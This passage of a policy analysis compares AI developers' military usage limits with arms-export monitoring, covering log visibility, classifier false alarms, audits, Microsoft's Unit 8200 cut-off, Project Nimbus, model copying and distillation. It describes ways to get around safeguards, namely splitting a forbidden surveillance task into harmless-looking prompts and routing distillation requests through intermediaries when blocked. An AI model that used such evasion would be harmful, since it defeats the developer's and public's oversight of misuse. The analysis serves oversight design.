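Claude Gov's limits are much better established than the strengths of OpenAI's arrangement. A court examined the Claude Gov arrangement in a case where the opposing side could challenge the facts, while the public knows about OpenAI's mostly from the company's own description.

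### Self-hosting

When a customer hosts a model itself, the developer sees nothing of its use unless the customer chooses to share it. The customer decides whether to keep logs, and it can read every prompt, switch off any classifier that came with the model and install its own. If the model is open-weight, the developer may not even know that the customer exists. A licence could require regular reports on use, but the developer would have to take the customer's word for them, as an arms exporter does when a buyer counts its own missiles.

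| Form of supply | Who holds the logs | Who can read prompts | Who can run or change classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hosted access | the developer or its cloud partner | the developer, within its privacy terms | the developer |
| Government cloud | depends on the contract | depends on the contract | depends on the contract; some developers have lifted their usual safeguards |
| Classified network, Claude Gov | the Pentagon or its contractors | the Pentagon or its contractors | not Anthropic; the one monitoring safeguard can't block anything |
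| Classified network, OpenAI | not public | not public, though OpenAI says cleared staff are "in the loop" | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Self-hosting | the customer | the customer | the customer |

Claude Gov runs on a commercial company's cloud, but what the developer can see is closer to self-hosting than to commercial access.

### What a complete log would leave out

If a developer received every prompt and answer from a military customer, it would know far more about the customer's conduct than an arms inspector who counts rifles in a storeroom. It would still have trouble finding breaches of the terms developers care about most.

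Purpose would be the hardest thing to establish. A list of telephone numbers doesn't show whether a court approved its collection, whether the people on it are Americans, or whether the analyst is tracing a kidnapper or a journalist. The same request could be lawful in one office and forbidden in another. Officials can supply the missing facts, but on a secret network the developer may have no right to ask for them.

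A log also ends with the model's answer. If a model ranks twenty buildings as possible targets, the log will contain the ranking, but it won't show whether an officer spent two hours checking the list against other intelligence or approved it in ten seconds. A rule that requires human control depends on that difference. The log also won't show whether someone copied the ranking into another system that acts on it automatically.

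Users can also divide a forbidden task into parts that look innocent. One person asks for a program that matches names across two spreadsheets, another for a way to clean up postal addresses, and a third for code that draws a network of contacts. Many ordinary offices need all three. Someone can then combine them into a surveillance tool and run it on millions of records without sending the model another prompt. A developer might see the pattern, but only if it knew that the users' accounts were connected and could link their requests.

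Logs show more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task by itself with tools such as a file system or a database. They may include which files the model opened, what it searched for and where it sent the results. Such a record would make it fairly easy to check a term that forbids the model to query a particular database, but for a term that forbids "mass surveillance", someone would still have to decide how many people count as a mass and which kinds of analysis count as surveillance.

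### A hypothetical case: ten million prompts

No one can read all the prompts of a large military customer, so a developer would have to rely on a classifier to choose which ones people should read. The invented numbers below show why even a very accurate classifier leaves a lot of work.

Suppose a customer sends 10 million prompts in a year, and 100 of them break the usage policy. A classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

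- Forbidden prompts flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Permitted prompts flagged by mistake: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9 percent

The classifier misses only five violations, but more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Permitted prompts outnumber forbidden ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on permitted prompts produces far more alarms than the violations do. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each alarm, checking them all would take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. On a classified network, the reviewer would also need a security clearance.

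A better classifier would help, but its false-alarm rate would have to be very low. If the rate fell tenfold, to 0.01 percent, about 9 percent of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one permitted prompt in 105,000. A developer could also run a second classifier on the flagged prompts. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. In practice, the two classifiers are likely to make mistakes on the same prompts, such as a lawful foreign-intelligence request that looks just like a domestic one.

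Grouping alarms by account may be more useful. Suppose the 10 million prompts come from 100,000 users. False alarms then average one per ten users, so a single analyst responsible for all 95 real alarms would stand out. The method works much less well if 100 people each send one forbidden prompt, or if some lawful jobs regularly set off the classifier. It also requires logs that tie prompts to accounts, which Anthropic lacks for Claude Gov.

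Checking serial numbers is much simpler. An inspector checks whether the number on a missile matches one on a list. If the inspector misreads a digit, a second look will correct the error, and nobody needs to know why the buyer wanted the missile. A mismatch gives the exporter a specific question to ask the buyer, whereas a classifier alarm usually gives the developer only a reason to start an inquiry, which may require information the customer doesn't want to share.

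### Who else could look

Someone other than the developer could read the logs. Many of the facts the developer lacks, such as the legal authority for a search or what an officer did with a list of targets, are in government files. An inspector with access to both the logs and the files could settle cases that an engineer at an AI company could not.

The Pentagon's inspector general, whose office has already audited the monitoring of American missiles in Ukraine and Israel, is an obvious candidate to review the highest risk scores that Claude Gov has recorded. Investigators could read the prompts behind those scores and interview the people who sent them. This would require no new technology, since the scores already exist. The main objection is that an inspector general belongs to the department under investigation and normally checks whether staff have followed the law and the department's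 own rules. An audit would therefore cover a developer's red line only if the contract or a department policy adopted it.

Independent auditors would be further removed from the customer. In one possible arrangement, the customer would keep the logs on its own network, where cleared auditors would examine them. The auditors would tell the developer only whether the customer had kept to the terms and how many violations they had found, so no secret prompts would leave the network. To make deletions detectable, each log entry could carry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Removing or changing an entry would then break the chain, provided the auditors held a copy of some of the codes. The chain would not reveal work done on a system outside the log.

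Auditors would need the classifier's scores to choose which prompts to read. In the hypothetical case above, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would have less than a 10 percent chance of containing even one violation. If the auditors instead read the roughly 10,000 prompts that the classifier had flagged, they would find 95 violations. The developer's classifier and the outside auditor therefore work best together, even if the developer never sees the results for individual prompts.

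Auditing of this kind might answer part of the Pentagon's complaint. Officials told Axios that the military could not argue with Anthropic over individual uses, before or after the event. Auditors would keep the company out of those arguments, but the Pentagon would have to accept their judgement of its compliance. On a related question, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the public would do better to rely on independent assessments of the risks of AI companies than on the companies' own word.

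People with no access can still learn a little, although the inventories of AI uses that US agencies must publish exempt the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for traces of AI writing in public documents. They studied just over 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese sources, including a US Army journal and the Chinese army's newspaper. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into passages and estimated what fraction of the text was AI-generated. The researchers compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with others from 2021, before language models were in mass use.

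The scores for 2021 were close to zero, which suggests that the detector rarely mistakes ordinary official prose for AI text. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The AI-written fraction averaged 5 percent for the American sources and 7 percent for the Chinese ones, with wide margins of error. It reached 10 percent in *Military Review*, the Army journal, and 13 percent in documents from China's internet regulator. Press releases from the White House science office and AI-related documents in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official gazette, showed no sign of AI writing.

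These results are early, and some of the 2026 samples are tiny, with only five documents from the White House office. Pangram helped fund the work. Atkinson and O'Bryan also warn that writers can evade detectors, and that differences in language and document type make countries hard to compare. Still, a journalist or a university could repeat the test every month without anyone's permission, and a sudden rise might show where to request contracts or interviews. The method can reveal that people at an institution use AI to write, but it can't yet reliably identify which model they use, so a developer couldn't use it to recognise its own product. It also works only on text that governments publish, which leaves out intelligence analysis and the selection of targets.

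## Can a developer cut off a government, and what does that achieve?

A developer that learns of a breach from its own logs or a newspaper can stop supplying the customer. If the model runs on the developer's computers, this takes minutes, and the customer loses access to the model it was already using. Arms exporters can seldom take back or disable weapons they have already delivered. In 1982 the United States suspended new shipments of cluster munitions to Israel, but Israel kept the ones it had.

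The closest thing to a test came in September 2025, when Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit within weeks of the first press report. By then the unit had apparently moved its data, and it reportedly planned to use a supplier whose contract forbids such a cut-off.

### Five ways to withdraw a model

Suppose again that an analyst at an intelligence service asks a hosted model about domestic telephone records, and that the developer finds out. It could:

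- close the service's account, so that everyone there loses the model at once
- disable one subscription, such as the one the analyst's department uses, and leave the rest running
- block a type of request, by having a classifier stop prompts that seem to analyse domestic call records
- decline to renew the contract, which lets the service keep using the model until the term ends
- withhold newer versions while still providing the current one

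A developer can close an account, disable a subscription or block requests only if it controls the running system. It can decline a renewal or withhold a new version without that control, as long as the customer wants something more from it.

In a classified deployment the developer usually has no such control. Anthropic cannot access Claude Gov once it is installed, so if the company had ended its contract in early 2026, the copies in use would have kept working. The Pentagon might have stopped using them because it had lost the right to, but the software would not have forced it to stop. OpenAI's arrangement may be an exception. If the company can update its classifiers on the classified network, as it says, it can presumably block a type of request there too.

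Anthropic's remaining hold over such a customer is the next version of the model, much as an arms maker's is the supply of spare parts. Arms can depend on continuing service too, so the usual contrast between arms as a one-time delivery and AI as a continuous service is one of degree. A fighter jet needs parts and maintenance for decades, and a buyer who loses them will eventually have jets that can't fly. That can take a very long time. Iran kept some of its American F-14s flying for decades after the United States stopped supplying parts in 1979. A model on a classified network is closer to a one-time delivery than most AI. It needs no parts and doesn't wear out, so in this respect its developer has less of a hold than a jet maker. But it becomes outdated, because it lacks information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, and the customer's adversaries may be using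 something newer.

How much a developer gains by withholding the next version therefore depends on how fast models are improving and whether a competitor will sell an equally good one. The customer's habits matter too. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon, which had chosen to stop using Claude, gave itself six months to phase it out.

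### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, roughly the counterpart of the American NSA. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was keeping a huge archive of Palestinians' telephone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Guardian investigated with two Israeli outlets, Local Call and +972 Magazine, using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and from Israeli intelligence.

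Unit 8200's own servers previously had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both sides then built the unit a separate area within Azure, where it could store the calls of millions of people. Israeli sources described the aim as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, although it is unclear from the documents how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

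Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and, often, as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes and that the company had not known its services were storing civilians' calls. One source thought Microsoft's managers in Israel must have guessed, since the unit had told them that it had run out of space and that the files were audio.

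In May 2025, after a first review of its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft announced that, from what it knew so far, it had kept to its human-rights commitments. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from IHRB, an institute that studies business and human rights, says the review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least".

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out. The company's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but it had also promised not to look at their content. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had therefore used only the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These showed how much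 storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands, and that it was using AI services. Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft therefore never listened to a call. It learned from journalists what the files were supposed to contain, and its own records confirmed that the ministry was storing large amounts of data where the journalists had said. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith said, more cautiously, that the company had found evidence that "supports elements of" the Guardian's reporting.

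On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's article, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled "specified" ministry subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. Everything else continued, including the company's work on Israel's cyber defence. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups published a letter in October asking Microsoft to go further and suspend any business that was contributing to serious abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies.

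### Had the data already gone?

Israeli military officials told the press that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data beforehand. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, quotes them as saying "there is no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF", the Israeli armed forces. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved the archive out of the Netherlands after the first article. It apparently went to Amazon's cloud, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*, though neither Amazon nor the military responded to questions.

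It isn't clear how much warning Microsoft itself gave. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* repeats the Guardian's report that the company told Israeli officials of the violation the week before the news came out. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. But the unit probably didn't need formal notice, since it could read the Guardian on 6 August and Microsoft's announcement nine days later.

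Fifty days was long enough for the unit to copy the data. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the amount held in the Dutch data centre at up to 8,000 terabytes. Copying that much in 50 days would have required a steady connection of about 15 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a large data centre. At 100 gigabits per second, it would have taken just over a week.

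A US criminal case has since cast some doubt on the claim that the unit lost nothing. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Their evidence includes six recordings of calls made that day, which the FBI received from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, a Shin Bet representative told the FBI in writing that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the six copies.

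Both accounts could be true. Unit 8200 may have saved its main archive while another agency's files, or files in a less important folder, stayed behind. The authorities might also have a second copy that a court would not accept as the original. Still, the Shin Bet's statement is better evidence than remarks by unnamed officials who wanted to show that Microsoft had not hurt them. It suggests the transfer was less complete than they said.

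### What happened at Microsoft afterwards

The cut-off had consequences inside Microsoft. In May 2026 the company announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, would leave at the end of the month. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, links his departure to an investigation by a visiting team from headquarters into the subsidiary's work for the defence ministry. According to the article, headquarters believed that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry was using Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over running the office.

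According to ArcaMax, neither Microsoft nor Haimovich gave this as the reason. Microsoft also declined to answer Globes' questions. No Azure for Apartheid, an employee group that campaigns against Microsoft's Israeli contracts, accused the company of covering up its own actions, according to The National (2026). If Globes is right, though, Microsoft had a problem that arms exporters know well from their embassies, which is that the people closest to the customer had the best chance of noticing misuse but also the most to lose by reporting it.

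Microsoft's June 2026 report lists five changes. The company is strengthening its review of national-security contracts before signing them, and looking again at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It will periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security, and how they apply when a project grows or political circumstances change. It is also giving staff more guidance, and has opened a channel for them to report concerns anonymously.

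The periodic reviews in Microsoft's new process come closest to end-use monitoring. A customer's project can change a great deal after the contract is signed, and the reviews are supposed to catch such changes. The reviewers will apparently still not see any content, because the report reaffirms the company's privacy promise and proposes no exception. They will have to rely on billing records, what the customer tells them and employees who speak up. The reporting channel may prove more useful than the reviews, because both the Guardian's investigation and Microsoft's own depended on people who knew what was going on.

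The case also bears on two hypotheses drawn from arms exports. The first was that suppliers rarely confirm a breach when the term names a purpose rather than a place or an item. "Mass surveillance of civilians" is a purpose, so Microsoft's enforcement of the term counts against this hypothesis. However, Microsoft had unusual help from leaks, and a developer whose customer never leaks would be in a much weaker position. The second hypothesis was that suppliers punish valuable customers less. Microsoft acted even though in 2023 it had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. But by the time it acted, employees were protesting and 60 investors had demanded a review of its oversight. According to Globes, the company was also worried about its legal position in Europe, where the servers were. The sanction it chose was narrow, which fits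 the hypothesis better than its decision to act.

### Project Nimbus: a contract without an off switch

Israeli officials had worried about cut-offs for years. According to +972 Magazine, a 2022 Justice Ministry opinion warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human-rights violations might lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel, but Unit 8200 still went ahead with Microsoft.

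Israel's main cloud contract reportedly gives it more protection against a cutoff. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to Israeli ministries, security services and military units for an initial seven years. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract. According to +972, the contract forbids the companies from suspending Israel's access or restricting its use, even if Israel breaches their terms of service or the companies change their policies. If they do so, they face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

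Officials feared that a supplier might one day decide Israel was bad for business and stop selling to it. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This resembles the "all lawful purposes" wording in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. In both contracts, the customer's own state makes most of the law that limits the customer.

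The leaked documents also describe a way for the companies to warn Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data and bars them from disclosing the order. They would pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the foreign country's dialling code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States. This protects Israel against other governments, not against the suppliers, but it shows how thoroughly the officials had considered the risks of storing secrets on a foreign company's computers.

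Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Its spokesperson said the company had been "very clear" about the contract and the terms governing it, that nothing had changed, and that the report was another attempt to "falsely imply otherwise". Google also denied being involved in anything illegal. Amazon said it respects its customers' privacy, does not discuss its relationships with them without their consent, and has no "visibility into their workloads". The Finance Ministry said both companies were bound by "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", but would not disclose those obligations. Neither the companies nor the ministry directly denied that the no-suspension term exists.

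Other documents make the report more credible. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes a contract overview from the Israeli government's procurement website, which states that only the "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply to the cloud services. Google had repeatedly told journalists that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Google's statement could still be literally true if the adjusted terms contain some version of Google's, but the ministry keeps the text confidential. In December 2020, before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers warned executives that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The lawyer also warned that Israel could change the contract on its own, and that Google would have almost no ability to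 sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted use.

A supplier bound by a no-suspension term can still physically switch off the service. Amazon could close an account and accept the penalties, and a court in Europe or the United States might order it to. The penalties would probably deter a company from acting on suspicion or because its employees were protesting. The Israel Democracy Institute published a warning that the supplier's ability to cut off service leaves Israel exposed, because "servers may be local, but the kill switch sits abroad".

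### What the cut-off achieved

Microsoft acted quickly by the standards of arms monitoring. It disabled the unit's subscriptions 50 days after a press report, while 23 of the State Department's cases of suspected arms violations had been open for more than three years. But the unit had begun using Azure for this purpose in 2022, so the archive had existed for about three years before anyone outside the project objected.

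The sanction was also precise in one sense, because Microsoft disabled some subscriptions and did not cut off the rest of the ministry. It could not be more selective without looking at the content. If the same subscription held both an archive of a whole population's calls and evidence for a murder trial, Microsoft could not block one and keep the other. The al-Muhtadi case suggests that something like this may have happened. A developer that can read prompts could be more selective by blocking only one type of request, although its classifier would still stop some lawful work.

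Berger asks how far such a policy should extend. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, and not only to the use of its servers, it might also have to worry about Word, Excel and Windows. Microsoft applied the policy only to cloud and AI services, so an analyst who listens to the calls on another company's servers can still write the report in Word.

Cutting off a government without notice might leave its army without maps or translation software in the middle of an operation, and Berger argues that companies that store a security agency's data must be extremely careful for this reason. But several weeks' notice gives the customer time to move the forbidden project elsewhere. Notice matters less to that project if the customer only sends prompts to a hosted model, because there may be no archive to move. The customer would need another model, and could switch quickly if its software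 already worked with more than one. Notice would still protect lawful users, who need time to adapt. So a developer can probably give more warning than Microsoft could, provided that it blocks the forbidden use in the meantime.

The largest weakness of a cutoff is that the customer can switch to another provider. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the archive to Amazon. If it did, the archive went from a company that had just enforced its terms against mass surveillance to one that has reportedly agreed never to suspend the customer. The surveillance would then continue with less chance of interruption. Globes reported that by May 2026, military computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software.

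Microsoft can reasonably reply that it never promised to end the surveillance. Smith wrote that it is "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. On this view, a cut-off succeeds if the company is no longer taking part. The cut-off may also have forced the unit to spend money and effort, and it made the practice far more widely known. But people who expect usage limits to prevent harm usually want more than that. To prevent harm, the main suppliers would all need similar terms and the freedom to enforce them, and a government that buys on the scale of Nimbus can choose suppliers that give up that freedom. The winning companies reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

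### How customers protect themselves

The simplest lesson other governments can take from Unit 8200's experience is to keep a backup outside the supplier's reach and to test it, since the Shin Bet's missing originals show that a backup can have gaps. They can also divide their work among several suppliers so that no single one can stop it. For AI models, this means writing software that can send the same request to different developers' models, and training staff to use more than one.

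Contract terms such as those in Nimbus protect the customer against the supplier's own decisions, and local data centres offer some protection against foreign courts. According to Globes, Google and Amazon agreed to build theirs in Israel partly to keep government data away from foreign regulation. Microsoft's use of Dutch servers exposed data to foreign regulation, and campaigners saw this as the company's weak point.

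Self-hosting gives the most complete protection, because a supplier can't switch off a model that runs on the customer's own computers. Unit 8200 chose Azure because it didn't think its own servers could hold the calls of an entire population, though one source told +972 Magazine that buying the equipment would have been significantly cheaper. A model needs much less storage. One with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, compared with up to 8,000 for the data in the Netherlands. The customer would still need expensive processors and engineers to maintain them, and it would have to ask the developer for every improvement.

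Berger expects that if cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reports that Microsoft's decision caused wider concern in Israel. Such a shift would be a serious problem for a developer that wants to limit how governments use its models, because once a customer moves from hosted access to self-hosting, the developer can no longer see the customer's prompts or cut off its access. The threat of a cut-off may work best if the developer uses it rarely and says in advance when it would apply.

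Berger also sees a good reason for suppliers to keep the power to cut off a government. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and an intelligence service under pressure to prevent the next attack is unlikely to restrain itself, so the supplier may be the only outsider able to object. A contract could preserve some of that power without making the customer fear a sudden cutoff. The developer might promise never to interrupt a short list of services, such as air defence or medical evacuation, and keep the right to disable others after giving notice and hearing the customer's reply. Microsoft followed roughly this procedure with the Israeli ministry, but had to devise much of it after the breach. The ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale, so they could write such a procedure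 into the new contract.

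## What becomes of a usage limit once the model has been copied?

Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's subscriptions because the archive was on Microsoft's own computers. A developer cannot cut off access to a copy of its model that runs somewhere else, and a model is far easier to copy than a weapon.

If a defence ministry secretly passes 40 missiles to a militia, its own soldiers have 40 fewer, and the militia can fire each one only once. An inspector can find that the missiles are missing and, if one turns up on a battlefield, use its serial number to trace it to the ministry.

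When a contractor copies a file of model weights, the ministry still has the original, so it may never notice. A ministry that makes the copy itself also gives up nothing. An inspector could confirm that the right file is in the right place by calculating its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But every copy has the same checksum, so the test would prove only that at least one copy is where it should be. Nor can an inspector confirm that a customer has deleted a model at the end of a contract, because other copies may exist. Each copy can also answer any number of prompts without being used up.

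Copying a model takes minutes. A model with a trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up one terabyte if each weight needs one byte. A line carrying 10 gigabits per second moves those 8 trillion bits in about 13 minutes. Starting from one copy, if every holder made another every 13 minutes, there would be 1,024 copies after ten rounds, in a little over two hours. Current models are about this size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its weights take up only 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. The same line would move them in 19 minutes, and they fit on a portable drive.

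### How a state comes to hold a model

A developer may publish the weights for anyone to download (open release), or give them to one customer under contract (licensed self-hosting). Someone may also leak or steal the weights. A state can obtain a similar model through distillation, in which engineers train their own model on the original model's answers. The developer keeps different powers in each case.

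| Route | Usage policy | Telemetry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | licence terms, which a downloader can ignore | none | none |
| Licensed self-hosting | a contract with a known customer | what the customer chooses to report | the right to use the model ends, but the file remains until the customer deletes it |
| Leak or theft | no agreement with the holder | none | takedown notices against public copies |
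| Imitation | account terms, which don't bind users of the new model | prompts, while the imitator is collecting answers | closing accounts stops further collection only |

Licensed self-hosting leaves the developer with more control than other kinds of copying, because the developer knows who the customer is and can withhold the next version. Anthropic is in a similar position with Claude Gov, which it supplies but can't observe. A developer could also encrypt the weights and have the customer's machines request a new key every month, so that the model would stop working if the developer stopped issuing keys.

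An army is unlikely to accept such a lock on anything it needs in war. Israel reportedly had Google and Amazon agree never to suspend its cloud services, whereas a supplier could cut off a locked model by withholding the monthly key. Someone with full control of the machine may also be able to copy the weights when the computer decrypts them for use, unless the chip itself protects its memory.

### Open release: Llama and the Chinese army

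Meta published several generations of its Llama models under terms that prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that researchers linked to China's army had built on Llama anyway. They cited a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the army's Academy of Military Science. The paper described ChatBIT, a Llama model trained further on military dialogue and meant to process intelligence and support operational decisions. The researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command.

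Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". An arms exporter making the same complaint could also have suspended the next delivery, but Meta could not withhold its newer models because anyone could download them. Meta also had no usage data that could have revealed the project, which became known because the researchers published their work.

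ChatBIT may not have been very useful. The researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (pieces of words) in ordinary training. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put the system into service. But Meta's terms did not prevent this work, or the work in two other papers that Pomfret and Pang found. In one, two researchers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming electronic systems from the air. The other was about using Llama in police intelligence.

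The same month, Meta changed its policy to open Llama to US government agencies, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. Chinese researchers had already used the same file without permission.

China's army has since gained many domestic models to choose from. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two US House committees, which found that the army had explored running models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on isolated internal networks, for software development and AI agents. These developers may have no objection, but any that did would be no better placed than Meta to notice or prevent the use.

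### OpenAI's open-weight models and the drone swarm

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. By November, they had attracted interest from the US military and its contractors, who wanted AI systems they could customise and run offline, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a note on a WIRED article.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (February 2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two companies competing to build voice-controlled drone swarms for the Pentagon. OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026) values the competition at $100 million. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, be part of the weapons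 integration or have authority over targets.

Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team and left the company in 2025, writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the trial used open-weight models. Shoker notes that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg that this use would need to comply with the company's usage policy, but argues that the policy is ambiguous. The trial may break the policy if translating an order to a drone counts as helping to build a weapon, but it complies if the model counts as separate from the weapon around it.

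Even a clear policy would be hard to apply here. OpenAI may learn a lot about this trial as a partner in it. But if a contractor later gave the model a larger role, such as sorting possible targets, OpenAI would receive no signal from the model.

The trial also qualifies an argument OpenAI made two weeks later about its classified agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI argued that keeping its models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device. This may be true of the models it hosts, but its smaller open-weight model has only about 20 billion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 10 gigabytes, which could fit on a good laptop or possibly a large drone. That model is much weaker than the ones in OpenAI's cloud, so the restriction still keeps the company's best models off such devices.

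### Leaks and theft

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People could download them through BitTorrent, where users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but it couldn't delete the copies people already had. That July, it released Llama 2 for general download.

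The leak may be connected to ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang write that the researchers started from Llama 2 but date that model's release to February 2023, while the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) puts it five months later. If the researchers actually used the first LLaMA, they either received it from Meta as approved applicants or took it from a leaked copy.

In arms terms, a leak is a failure of custody, and developers can guard against it in some of the ways that armies guard missiles. They can limit who may open the file, require two people for sensitive steps and look for unusual transfers. They can also limit how fast data leaves. If the computers that hold the weights can send out only 10 megabits per second in total, a terabyte takes more than nine days to transfer, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced a control of this type in May 2025. The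 limit does not stop an employee who can connect a drive directly to the machine, and it protects only the developer's own premises. Every customer that hosts the model needs equally good security, because the weights can leak from any one of them.

A thief never agreed to the developer's usage policy, so the only limits on a stolen model are those that training built into it. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret. Copying a model leaves nothing missing from an inventory, so unless the copy appeared in public, for example on BitTorrent, the developer might never find out.

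### Imitation

Imitating a model requires only an account with its developer, not a copy of the model file. Developers legitimately distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually violates the account's terms.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. They wrote in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges with models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies also describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass on requests and hide their origin, and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If a model's developer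 blocked one path, requests switched automatically to another.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and said the country's AI came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry instead described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The commerce ministry has a point about the technique, but the companies may still have broken the terms of their accounts.

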